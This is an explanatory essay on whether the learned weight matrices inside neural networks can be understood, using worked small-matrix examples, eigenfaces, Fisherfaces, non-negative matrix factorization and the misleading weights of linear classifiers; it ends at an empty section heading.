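# Whether the large learned matrices inside AI systems can be understood

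## What a learned matrix does and what it would mean to understand it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Most of the computation uses weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. These numbers are set by training rather than by a programmer. Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts every entry in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion learned numbers, and Sanderson (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, counts 604 million in a single one of its matrices.

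Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of "giant inscrutable matrices" in a list of the dangers of AI on the website of his research institute, MIRI, and the phrase is still in use. The arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper, and several of the things that make a matrix hard to understand already appear in one with six entries.

### Rows, columns and parts

Take this matrix, with two rows and three columns:

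```
W  =   3   2   2
       2   3  −2
```

The matrix turns three inputs into two outputs. The first row gives the first output, which is 3 times the first input plus 2 times the second plus 2 times the third. The second row gives the second output in the same way. For the inputs (1, 0, 2), the outputs are 7 and −2. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and machine-learning researchers call the operation a linear projection. Linear means that doubling all the inputs doubles the outputs, and that adding two sets of inputs adds their outputs.

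A row shows how one output depends on all the inputs. Among input vectors of a given length, the one that points the same way as the first row, (3, 2, 2), makes the first output largest. A column shows how one input affects each output. Each unit of the third input raises the first output by 2 and lowers the second by 2. A matrix of any size can be read both ways. Sanderson describes the rows of a large matrix as questions asked of the input in parallel, and the columns as what gets added to the result.

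The same matrix is also a sum of two simpler ones:

```
 3   2   2        2.5   2.5   0         0.5  −0.5   2
             =                    +
 2   3  −2        2.5   2.5   0        −0.5   0.5  −2
```

In each matrix on the right, one row is a multiple of the other. Such a matrix is called rank-one. It responds to only one direction in the input and produces output along only one direction. The first matrix adds the first two inputs and sends 2.5 times their sum to both outputs. The second computes the first input minus the second plus four times the third, then sends half of that to the first output and minus half to the second. For the input (1, 0, 2), the two matrices give (2.5, 2.5) and (4.5, −4.5), which add up to (7, −2) as before.

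A matrix has many splits of this sort. The one above is its singular value decomposition, or SVD, in which the input directions, here (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 4), are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each part has a strength, called its singular value, here 5 and 3. The squares of these strengths, 25 and 9, add up to 34, which is also the sum of the squares of the six entries, so the stronger part accounts for about 74% of the matrix by that measure. No other rank-one matrix is closer to W. For a matrix with thousands of rows, the SVD therefore lets researchers examine the parts in order of strength, but it doesn't guarantee that the parts mean anything. The SVD requires perpendicular directions, and there is no general reason for the directions a network uses to be perpendicular, especially if it stores more features than it has dimensions (the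 superposition hypothesis).

Eigenvectors are a close relative. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the factor is its eigenvalue. W is not square, but W multiplied by its own transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) is:

```
17   8
 8  17
```

This matrix turns (1, 1) into (25, 25) and (1, −1) into (9, −9). Its eigenvectors are the output directions of the SVD, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the strengths.

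### The same function with different entries

The six entries of W depend on how one chooses to describe the two outputs. Suppose that a second matrix, with the single row (1, 2), reads them. For the input above it computes 7 + 2 × (−2) = 3. Now turn the axes on which the two outputs are measured by 45 degrees. To two decimals, W becomes

```
 3.54   3.54    0
−0.71   0.71   −2.83
```

and the row that reads it becomes (2.12, 0.71). The intermediate outputs are now 3.54 and −6.36 where they were 7 and −2. Every entry of both matrices has changed, one of them to zero. The final answer is still 3, and it will agree with the old answer for every other input too, because the second matrix undoes the turn that the first one made. The set of axes in which one describes a list of numbers is its basis. Where the basis is free in this way, a single entry may mean nothing, and somebody who puzzles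 over why one weight is 3 and its neighbour 2 is studying an accident of description. The rank-one parts are sturdier: their strengths stay at 5 and 3, and their directions turn along with the axes.

Multiplying these two matrices gives the single row (7, 8, −2), which produces the same result as applying both in turn. Any stack of matrices can be combined this way, so a network of a hundred purely linear layers could compute nothing that one layer cannot. To prevent this, designers put a simple function, called a nonlinearity, between the matrices. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

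Sanderson shows why this is useful with an invented example. In it, one direction in a list of numbers stands for the first name Michael, another for the surname Jordan and a third for basketball, and one row of a matrix equals the Michael direction plus the Jordan direction. The row's weighted sum is 2 for Michael Jordan and at most 1 for Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan. After a bias of −1 is added (a constant that training sets along with the matrix), only the full name gives a positive result, and ReLU sets everything else to zero. If the matching column of the next matrix holds the basketball direction, the network adds "basketball" only when both names are present. Without the bias and ReLU, it would also add some of the basketball direction for Michael Phelps.

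A neuron is one output of a weight matrix after the nonlinearity. Its row in the matrix before it determines which inputs activate it, and its column in the matrix after it determines what it adds to the output. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) applies this reading to real language models and conjectures that each row captures patterns in the preceding text and each matching column represents the words likely to follow. Real neurons may not be as tidy as the Jordan neuron, and Sanderson himself adds that they very rarely represent a single clean thing.

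The nonlinearity also makes the choice of axes matter. ReLU turns the outputs (7, −2) into (7, 0). On the turned axes, the same outputs are (3.54, −6.36), which ReLU changes to (3.54, 0), and turning that back gives (2.5, 2.5) instead of (7, 0). Because ReLU acts on each axis separately, the axes at that point in the network are special, and it makes sense to ask what an individual neuron does.

Most current language models are transformers, which contain both kinds of place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard design. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In GPT-3, this list is 12,288 numbers long. Every layer reads the list and adds its result to it, so at any depth the list equals the starting values plus everything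 that earlier layers have added. Each attention head uses four matrices to carry information from one token to another. The query and key matrices produce the numbers that determine how much one token draws on another, the value matrix extracts the information to be moved, and the output matrix writes it into the residual stream. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, sit between the attention steps and process each token separately. One matrix reads the residual stream into a longer list, a nonlinearity acts on that list, and a second matrix writes the result back. MLPs hold about two thirds of GPT-3's weights. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the final list into a score for every token that could come next.

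The neurons of an MLP have meaningful axes, but no operation in the residual stream singles out an axis. In principle, one could therefore rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In real models, however, some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its adjustments separately for each coordinate.

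### Reading the numbers and understanding them

Anyone who has the weights can print every entry of a learned matrix and follow every multiplication. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from the fact that researchers have a complete description of an image classifier but cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights and operations. They argue that this description is not compact enough to provide understanding. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can run in 255,168 ways. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go, and they suspect that networks which deal with a complicated world will also resist compression. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the point formally. A step-by-step trace of the computation always exists,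 and it even amounts to a proof that the network gives a particular output for a particular input, but it is neither concise nor illuminating.

A language model can print and multiply the numbers faster than a person, which makes it easier to see the gap between calculating with a matrix and understanding it. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text with no way to run them. The model's local arithmetic was good. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, it found the pattern of signs in the last matrix that separates vehicles from animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, the model found the right grouping again, but it still named the classes by the usual order and misidentified every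 pair it interpreted. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one that sorts animal photographs.

These were mostly single runs with one model, and another result is more favourable. Takehi and colleagues, whose report prompted Ahmed's test, had GPT-6 Astra directly edit 0.016% of a small language model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. But as Ahmed points out, a model can find an effective edit through search as well as through understanding, so the improvement does not show how much GPT-6 Astra understood.

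The difficulty is explaining what the numbers do together. People who claim to have done this mean quite different things, so it helps to sort their claims by strength.

The weakest is a *description*, which states the inputs on which a part of the network is active or matters, such as "This neuron is active on pictures of dogs." That can be true and useful even if the neuron has no effect on whether the network answers "dog". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that a label can fit a feature well and still fail a causal test.

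A *causal account* describes how the part affects the output and is confirmed by removing or changing the part. Removing a part is called ablation. The experimenter sets the part's activation (the number it computes on a particular input) to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, runs the rest of the network as usual, and compares the results. If performance drops, the part was necessary. In a sufficiency test, the experimenter keeps only the proposed parts, replaces everything else with activations from an altered input, and checks whether the behaviour persists. Barez and colleagues report that circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, typically explain 60–80% of the variation in it. They also caution that many behaviours have redundant pathways. A part can seem unnecessary under ablation because another part does the same thing.

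The strongest claim to understanding is a *full account*, an explanation that covers the whole computation and predicts behaviour on new inputs. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay in favour of pursuing one, concedes that the goal has no watertight definition and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests. One reply to the essay argues that the goal is out of reach because AI systems take in more of the world's detail than any human could hold in mind. It adds that answering even a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer.

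*AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center, gives an exact criterion for fully understanding a network. An explanation must make it possible to deduce the network's accuracy from the weights, without sampling inputs. The surprising facts it takes from the weights are counted in bits, and any surprise that remains about the accuracy is added. Understanding is full if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. A 10-parameter network that locates the smaller of two numbers meets this criterion. Its explanation takes about 40 bits and gives an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

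The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The researchers also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what several of its neurons compute (one approximately keeps a running maximum) and used those ideas to build a network by hand that reaches 99%, but they still could not derive the original network's 95.3% accuracy.

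## Eigenfaces, a learned projection whose parts can be looked at

A matrix with more than a hundred thousand entries can be much easier to understand than the 432-parameter network that ARC's researchers could not fully explain. *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (Turk and Pentland, 1991) described a system that used a matrix to reduce a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels to seven numbers. The matrix had seven rows, each with one entry for each of the 16,384 pixels. Each row can therefore be displayed as a picture, which looks like a blurred, ghostly face. Turk and Pentland called these pictures eigenfaces.

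Turk (2013), in *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces*, recalls that Arbitron, which measured television audiences, wanted a set-top box that would recognize who was in the living room and ignore the family dog. Neural networks were one option, but their intermediate computations were hard to analyse, and Turk and Pentland wanted a method they could understand and debug. They took the core of their method from work on compressing pictures. Sirovich and Kirby (1987), in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, had shown that about 40 numbers were enough to rebuild the eyes and nose of a face with an error of roughly 3%.

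### From photographs to coefficients

Both pairs of researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical technique that finds the directions in which a dataset varies most.

The images must be aligned first, because otherwise the same pixel would hold an eye in one photograph and a cheek in the next. Sirovich and Kirby laid a cross-hair over the video picture, with the vertical line on the face's axis of symmetry and the horizontal line through the pupils, and adjusted the camera until all faces were equally wide. They also rescaled the brightness so that two small patches on the cheeks had the same level in every picture.

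The next step is to write each image as one long list of pixel values and average the lists to get the mean face. Subtracting the mean face from each image leaves only how that face differs from the average.

Then comes the search for directions. A direction here is itself a list of 16,384 numbers, scaled to length 1. A face's coefficient in that direction is the weighted sum of its differences from the mean, with these numbers as the weights. The first component is the direction in which the squared coefficients, averaged over all the faces, are largest. The second is the best direction among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. If Φ₁ to Φ_M are the M images after subtraction of the mean, component u_k maximizes

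```
λ_k = (1/M) × [ (u_k · Φ₁)² + (u_k · Φ₂)² + … + (u_k · Φ_M)² ]
```

and λ_k is the variance of the faces along it. These components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column per pixel that records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. They are also the input directions that an SVD finds in the table whose rows are the mean-subtracted images.

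For pictures of 16,384 pixels, the covariance matrix has about 268 million entries, and Sirovich and Kirby considered computing its eigenvectors "beyond the power of currently envisaged computers". They worked instead from a smaller matrix with one row and one column per image, a method that helps whenever there are fewer images than pixels. We can illustrate it with the matrix W from the previous section, treating its two rows, (3, 2, 2) and (2, 3, −2), as pictures of three pixels each and ignoring the mean. The pixels-by-pixels matrix, WᵀW, is 3 by 3, while the images-by-images matrix, WWᵀ, is only 2 by 2. The eigenvectors of WWᵀ are again (1, 1) and (1, −1). Used as weights for combining the two pictures, they give the sum, (5, 5, 0), and the difference, (1, −1, 4). Apart from their length, these are eigenvectors of the 3-by-3 matrix, with the same eigenvalues, 25 and 9. The larger matrix's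 third eigenvalue is zero, so leaving out its eigenvector loses no information about the pictures.

If WWᵀv = μv, then multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives WᵀW(Wᵀv) = μ(Wᵀv), so Wᵀv is an eigenvector of the large matrix WᵀW. Turk and Pentland had 16 training images, so they could solve a 16-by-16 problem instead of a 16,384-by-16,384 one. The mathematician Kun worked through the method on his blog with 76 faces of 36,000 pixels each. His computer ran out of memory while building the large matrix, which had over a billion entries, but the 76-by-76 version took one line of code. The proof also shows that every eigenface is a weighted mixture of the training photographs, so it depends on who was in them and how they were lit.

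The eigenvalues rank the components, and the user keeps as many as seem useful. Turk and Pentland kept seven. To identify a new face, their program subtracted the mean, calculated the seven coefficients and chose the known person whose stored coefficients were closest, or returned "unknown" if none were close enough.

Very different images can have the same coefficients. In the three-pixel example, adding (−2, 2, 1) to a picture changes neither of its two coefficients. The program therefore made a second check, measuring how far the image was from the version that the seven components could rebuild. This distance was 29.8 and 58.5 for two of the training faces, and 5,217.4 for an image that looked nothing like a face. Few later methods for reading a matrix show so directly when the reading has missed most of the input.

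Turk and Pentland also pointed out that a linear neural network can perform the same projection, using the eigenfaces as the weights between its input and hidden layer. In that sense the eigenface matrix is an ordinary weight matrix. But its entries come from a formula rather than gradual training, so each row has an exact definition. Each row is the direction of greatest variation left after removing the variation along the rows above it. The rows of a trained network have no comparable definition. It is still an open question whether an eigenface's direction corresponds to anything a person would recognize.

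### Sixteen people under changing conditions

To test the system, Turk and Pentland photographed 16 people in every combination of three head orientations, three head sizes and three lighting conditions. They stored each of the 432 pictures at six resolutions, for a total of over 2,500 images. Each training set contained one image per person, all taken under the same conditions. The program then used seven eigenfaces to assign every image in the database to one of the 16 people. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

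In a second experiment they let the program reject images as unknown. The table gives the results for both.

| What changed | Correct, with no rejections | Share rejected to avoid all errors | Correct, with 20% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 96% | 19% | 100% |
| Orientation | 85% | 39% | 94% |
| Head size | 64% | 60% | 74% |

Changes of lighting do less harm than changes of size because they leave the eyes and mouth on the same pixels. A change of size moves them to pixels where the rows of the matrix have weights meant for something else. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, though, because the background took up a significant part of the images, and PCA does not distinguish a face from what is behind it. Turk and Pentland later reduced this problem by fading out everything except the middle of the face.

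Turk lists further limits in his retrospective. The system needed frontal views, and it could not distinguish a change of lighting, pose or expression from a change of person. He seems to have been most bothered that he could not predict how many training images or eigenfaces a given application would need. Every row of the matrix had an exact mathematical definition, but its designers still had to measure its accuracy by testing. That falls short of ARC's standard for full understanding. Turk thought it was time to retire the method, since more robust ones had long outperformed it.

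### Five ways to inspect a component

A component can first be examined by displaying it as an image. Pixels where the training faces agree appear as uniform grey, and the others are lighter or darker, so the image shows where the faces differ. Because a component has negative entries, Sirovich and Kirby added a constant background to theirs before printing them. The image doesn't show why the faces differ at a given place. A dark band down one cheek could come from a shadow, the shape of the cheek, or a mix of the two.

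Adding the component to the mean face gives one face and subtracting it from the mean face gives another, and the two differ only in that component. Comparing them is usually easier than judging the map. When researchers did this in 1997 with three-dimensional scans of heads, the first component contained broad structural differences between men and women, and the heads' coefficients on it predicted their sex well. *Manipulating Face Gender* describes a related experiment on photographs. The researchers adjusted a face's coefficients on two components that were important for predicting sex, in a masculine or feminine direction. Young adults were slower and less accurate at judging the person's sex when male faces were feminized or female faces were masculinized. This is causal evidence that the components affect human viewers, but it doesn't establish whether a recognition program depends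 on them in the same way.

A third test is to rebuild a face from the mean and a limited number of components. Sirovich and Kirby printed the same face rebuilt from 10, 20, 30 and 40 components, and Kun found his example easy to recognize after about 30 of 76. Faces from outside the training set are harder to rebuild. Sirovich and Kirby's 115 training pictures were all of men, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, but 40 components rebuilt two women's faces with errors of 2.4% and 3.9%. The error was 7.8% for a third new face, which they deliberately lit badly. With only one picture of each face, this evidence is anecdotal, but it hints that lighting may affect the error more than the person's sex does.

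Rebuilding a face from the kept components gives a figure for how much they leave unexplained, but a small figure doesn't guarantee a good likeness. Rieck, in *Eigenfaces reconstructions*, calculated components from 100 uncropped photographs and kept enough of them to account for 95% of the variance. The rebuilt picture he shows captured mostly the position of the head and some of the lighting. After he cropped the photographs, the results looked more like the right person, with faint traces of a pair of glasses. The 95% refers to variance in brightness, summed over all pixels, and a change that matters a lot to a human observer may affect very few pixels.

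Removing components and measuring recognition, a form of ablation, directly tests whether those components are relevant to the task. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, tried this on 160 photographs of 16 people with varying light and expression. With the 30 strongest components, the error rate was 24.4%. When they skipped the first three and used the next 30, it fell to 15.3%, so the three components that accounted for most of the variation were making recognition worse. Other researchers had suggested dropping these three because they mostly captured lighting. Belhumeur and colleagues doubted that they contained lighting alone, and warned that dropping them could also remove information about identity. The lower error rate doesn't rule this out, because ablation measures a component's net effect.

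Finally, one can compare the coefficients with labels. O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues did so with a linear network that stored and recalled faces. Recalling a face amounts to adding up eigenvectors of the network's weight matrix, each multiplied by a coefficient, and they used these coefficients to classify Japanese and Caucasian faces by race and sex. In 1993 the group reported that components with larger eigenvalues were best for physical categories such as sex, while those with smaller eigenvalues were better for telling known faces from unknown ones. A program that keeps only the components with the largest eigenvalues therefore discards some of the information most useful for recognition.

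A correlation with a label is also the weakest of these five kinds of evidence, because the component may track something else that varies with the label. In one collection, all the Japanese men had very short hair and most of the Japanese women had mid-length or long hair. Hair length separated the sexes very well there, but much less well among the Caucasian faces, whose hairstyles varied more. In another set of faces, accuracy at classifying sex was 91.8% with the hair visible and 80% without it. In such pictures, a component that correlates with the label "male" could easily be a component for short hair.

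### Why most eigenfaces resist a name

Even with all these tools, few eigenfaces get a convincing name, partly because each one covers the whole face, with a positive or negative entry for every pixel. When a face is rebuilt, the components are added together, and many of them cancel part of what others have added. The components must also be perpendicular, even if the causes of variation are not. If long hair and narrow jaws tend to occur together in a set of photographs, the first component will contain both and a later one will contain whatever difference between them remains, so neither will represent hair alone.

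The sign of a component is arbitrary too. Sirovich and Kirby noted that an eigenpicture multiplied by any constant is still an eigenpicture, so even with its length fixed at 1, it can be multiplied by −1. This turns its light areas dark and reverses the sign of every face's coefficient, but the rebuilt faces stay the same. So we can ask which faces lie towards one end of an eigenface, but it makes no sense to ask whether the eigenface itself is male or female.

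A worse problem arises when two components are almost equally strong. Compare these two covariance matrices:

```
10    0.1         10.1   0
0.1   10          0      9.9
```

Both matrices have the eigenvalues 10.1 and 9.9, and their entries differ by at most 0.1. Yet the eigenvectors of the first are (1, 1) and (1, −1), while those of the second are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is a rotation of 45 degrees. If the two eigenvalues were equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane would be equally correct. Adding a few photographs to the training set can thus replace two eigenfaces with mixtures of the two. The plane they span may hardly move, so a program that uses both coefficients is unaffected, but a name given to either eigenface no longer fits.

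One can check for this by recalculating the components from random subsets of the faces. In one such experiment, the first component was very stable even in small samples and the next few were fairly stable, but the weaker ones changed a lot between samples. Those weaker components also contain much of the information about individual people.

The remaining difficulty is that PCA ranks directions by variance, and a direction with high variance may be irrelevant to the task. This would be true even if every component were perfectly stable. If lighting moves images by 10 units in one direction, and two people's faces differ by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction, the first component is the lighting. A program that keeps only this component cannot tell the two people apart.

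Real faces come uncomfortably close to this example. Belhumeur and colleagues cite an earlier finding that lighting and viewing direction almost always change an image of a face more than a change of person does. They also explain why lighting fits so neatly into a few components. On a perfectly matt surface without shadows, the brightness of a point is

```
brightness = reflectivity × (surface direction · light)
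```

where "light" is a list of three numbers that gives the direction and intensity of the lamp. Each pixel is a weighted sum of these three numbers, so every possible picture of a motionless face is a mixture of just three pictures. Shadows, shiny skin and changes of expression break the rule, but it holds well enough for a linear method to find lighting first.

### Asking for differences between people

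Belhumeur and colleagues' reply was to change what the projection maximizes. PCA never uses the names of the people in the photographs. Their method, which they called Fisherfaces after the statistician Ronald Fisher, uses the names to separate the variation into two kinds. For a single direction w, it maximizes

```
variation between the averages of different people, along w
───────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
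variation among pictures of the same person, along w
```

A direction that mostly captures lighting has a large denominator and scores badly. When there are fewer images than pixels, the denominator is always zero in some directions, because no person's training pictures vary along them. The method therefore first uses PCA to reduce each of the N images of c people to N − c coefficients, then applies Fisher's criterion to reduce these to at most c − 1.

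The researchers used two sets of photographs. The first, from Harvard, showed five people lit from systematically different angles. They trained each method on pictures with the lamp within 15 degrees of the camera's axis and tested it on pictures with the lamp up to 45 degrees away. The second, from Yale, was the one with 16 people and varying expressions. They removed one image at a time from this set and identified the person in it using the other 159.

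| Error rate | Eigenfaces | Eigenfaces without the first three | Fisherfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, lamp at 45 degrees | 41.5% | 27.7% | 4.6% |
| Yale, closely cropped | 24.4% | 15.3% | 7.3% |
| Yale, full face | 19.4% | 10.8% | 0.6% |

At 45 degrees, Fisherfaces needed four numbers per image and eigenfaces used ten. The 0.6% error rate, a single error in 160 pictures, deserves some suspicion because the full-face images included the outline of the head against a simple background. Belhumeur and colleagues expected much worse results if backgrounds or hairstyles had varied.

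A smaller experiment is more relevant to whether a matrix can be read. The researchers took 36 photographs, half of people wearing glasses, and used each method to tell the two halves apart. Ten eigenfaces gave an error rate of 52.6%, no better than chance. One Fisherface gave 5.3%, and it looked like a template for glasses when displayed as an image. This row of the matrix is easy to name because the researchers chose what it should distinguish before they calculated it. Eigenfaces are calculated without any such choice, so there is no reason for one to correspond to glasses in particular.

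Fisherfaces need labels and enough pictures of each person to show how that person's appearance varies. In *PCA versus LDA*, Martínez and Kak (2001) compared the two methods using seven images each of 50 people, training on two and testing on the other five. LDA (linear discriminant analysis) is the general name for Fisher's method. Plain PCA was the best method for 13 of the 21 possible training pairs when they used three dimensions, but Fisher's method was best for 18 when they used ten. When they trained on 13 images per person, Fisher's method did better than PCA, as they had expected.

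Other comparisons gave different results. *A Nonparametric Statistical Comparison of Principal Component and Linear Discriminant Subspaces* (Beveridge, 2001) found that Fisher's method always did worse than PCA when PCA used a suitable measure of distance. The best was the Mahalanobis distance, which divides differences along each component by the spread of the faces along it, so that the components with the most variance don't dominate the comparison for that reason alone. High-variance components may therefore be less harmful in themselves than the Yale results suggest, and some of the harm may come from how a program compares coefficients.

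### Faces as sums of parts

Neither PCA nor Fisher's method produces a component for a nose. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), in a version from 1999, does produce such parts, by forbidding subtraction. It starts with a table V that has one column per face and one row per pixel, and looks for two smaller tables with

```
V ≈ W × H,   no entry of W or H below zero
```

Each column of this W (a different table from the W above) is a basis image, and each column of H lists how much of every basis image one face contains. PCA also expresses the data as a product of two tables, but allows negative entries in both. With NMF, no basis image can subtract what another adds to a face. A basis image of a whole face is therefore of little use, since it would add features that many faces lack.

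The experiment used 2,429 frontal faces, aligned by hand on a grid of 19 by 19 pixels, and 49 basis images. PCA gave the usual whole faces, some distorted. NMF gave localized pieces, including mouths and noses in several positions and shapes. Many of the NMF coefficients were also zero, so each face used only some of the parts.

The same procedure works on text if V holds word counts. Applied to 30,991 encyclopedia articles with 200 basis columns, it grouped related words. The entry on the US Constitution was largely a sum of a column with "supreme" and "court" and another with "president" and "congress". Without any labels, the method also separated two meanings of "lead", which was prominent in one column next to "copper" and "steel" and in another next to "rules" and "law".

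These parts are easier to name than eigenfaces, but NMF has drawbacks, mostly mathematical ones. PCA has a single best answer, apart from signs and ties, and for a given number of components no other linear method rebuilds the training images with a smaller squared error. NMF starts from random tables and improves them step by step until it reaches a local optimum, which may depend on the starting tables. Its basis images have no natural order of strength, and the user has to choose their number in advance. NMF also does not learn how the parts fit together, for example that a mouth belongs below a nose. The 1999 work did not claim that the method would find parts in pictures taken from very different viewpoints, or that forbidding negative numbers is enough by itself. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coefficients, still gave whole faces on the same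 kind of data, because the parts of a face tend to appear together and so are not independent.

NMF also does not directly make the matrices inside a neural network understandable. These matrices contain negative weights, and cancellation between positive and negative contributions is part of the computation, so removing it would change the network being explained.

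## A linear classifier whose largest weights can mislead

Eigenface coefficients do not identify anyone until a program makes a decision from them. Suppose it only has to sort faces into two groups. It can multiply each coefficient by a decision weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold, which makes it a linear classifier. If the columns of a table V are the eigenfaces and b is the list of decision weights, the score is

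```
score = bᵀ [ Vᵀ(x − mean) ] = (Vb)ᵀ(x − mean)
```

The square brackets contain the coefficients. The right side combines the two steps into one, as is possible with any two matrices applied in turn, and Vb is a list with one weight per pixel. With Turk and Pentland's photographs, seven eigenfaces and seven decision weights would combine into a single picture of 16,384 pixels.

The three-pixel pictures in the previous section had the components (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 4). Decision weights of 2 and 1 combine these into the weight image (3, 1, 4), if we again ignore the mean and the components' lengths.

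Wichmann, Graf and colleagues (2005), in *Machine Learning Applied to Perception*, calculated such images for four linear classifiers that sorted 200 faces by sex. The simplest classifier chose the sex whose average face was closer, and its image was strongest around the eyes and the beard. The other three misclassified at most 1% of the faces, and their images spread over more of the face. Each image shows exactly how its classifier gets from pixels to a score. But the images can't all be maps of where male and female faces differ, because they differ from each other even though the faces were the same.

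The simplest classifier assigns a face to the group whose average is closer, and its weight image does show where the two groups differ. If p and q are the coefficients of the two average faces, a face with coefficients c is closer to p whenever 2(p − q) · c exceeds a certain constant. The weights are therefore p − q, up to scale, and the weight image is the difference between the two average faces. Training a classifier for accuracy generally gives other weights, which can be large at pixels where the two groups do not differ.

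### Weights that subtract noise

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains how a linear classifier's largest weights can mislead. Brain researchers train classifiers to infer what a person is doing from the readings of many sensors, and they often take a large weight as evidence that the relevant brain activity is present at that sensor. This inference can be wrong, so a surgeon who relied on a map of the weights could cut in the wrong place.

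Suppose one sensor records the signal s together with some noise d, such as a heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the noise:

```
x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d
```

The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which is exactly s. Its weights are (1, −1), equally large for both sensors, although the second contains none of the signal. The second sensor is useful because it lets the classifier subtract the noise from the first. Statisticians call this kind of input a suppressor variable, meaning one that is unrelated to the target by itself but improves the prediction when combined with others.

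Suppressors are common in ordinary data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may need a person's age to judge whether their blood pressure is unusual. Similarly, if a patch of wall behind a face in a photograph brightens and darkens with the lamp, a classifier can use the patch to correct the brightness of a cheek, and the wall will then appear in the weight image.

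The misleading weight can even be the largest. If the second sensor recorded the noise at half strength, its weight would have to be −2 to cancel the noise in the first. Haufe and colleagues also constructed two classes whose averages differ only in x₁. The correlation with the class label was 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone. The best combination reached 0.92, with a weight of 1 on x₁ and 2 on x₂.

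The sign of a weight can also mislead. If x₁ = s + d and x₂ = s + 2d, then 2x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal s, so the second input has a negative weight even though it rises with the signal. According to Haufe and colleagues, when two inputs have non-zero weights, one can conclude only that at least one of them contains the signal.

### From weights to patterns

To find out where the signal appears, one can multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the first example, if s and d are independent and both have variance 1, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1:

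```
2   1        1         1
        ×         =
1   1       −1         0
```

The result, (1, 0), is called the activation pattern, or simply the pattern. Each entry is the covariance between one input and the score. The general formula, which also covers several scores at once, is

```
A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹
```

where each column of W contains the weights for one score, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_ŝ that of the scores. With a single score, the last term just divides by the score's variance.

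The formula treats the inputs, with their averages subtracted, as a linear mixture, x = Aŝ + ε. It assumes that the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the scores ŝ and that no score is a combination of the others. Under these conditions, A is unique and is the table that rebuilds the inputs from the scores with the least squared error. But if the classifier has separated the signal from the noise badly, the leftover noise will also appear in the pattern.

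For a single eigenface, the weights and the pattern are the same image apart from scale, because multiplying an eigenvector by the covariance matrix only stretches it. A decision based on several eigenfaces is different, since the covariance matrix stretches each of them by its own eigenvalue. In the three-pixel example, where the eigenvalues are 25 and 9, the weight image (3, 1, 4) becomes

```
25 × 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 9 × 1 × (1, −1, 4) = (59, 41, 36)
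```

The third pixel has the largest weight but the smallest entry in the pattern. Nobody could discover this from the weights alone, because calculating the pattern also requires the covariance of the inputs, which has to come from data.

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal reached the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a stronger source of noise reached the upper-left and upper-right corners. When they trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, its weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true map of the signal. Penalizing large weights during training raised the correlation to 0.76, and a penalty that sets many weights to zero raised it to 0.65. All of these classifiers had large weights in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. The patterns calculated from the same classifiers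 had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true map.

They also examined five minutes of electrical recordings from the scalp of a person resting with closed eyes. From 59 electrodes they extracted five rhythms of roughly ten cycles per second. They then looked for a single source in the brain that could have produced each rhythm's pattern, and did the same for its weights. The best sources correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the weights at only 0.27 to 0.56. Nobody knows the true sources in a real brain, so this is weaker evidence than the simulation. Still, the sources found from the patterns lay in motor and visual areas, where earlier research had located such rhythms.

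### What a pattern leaves out

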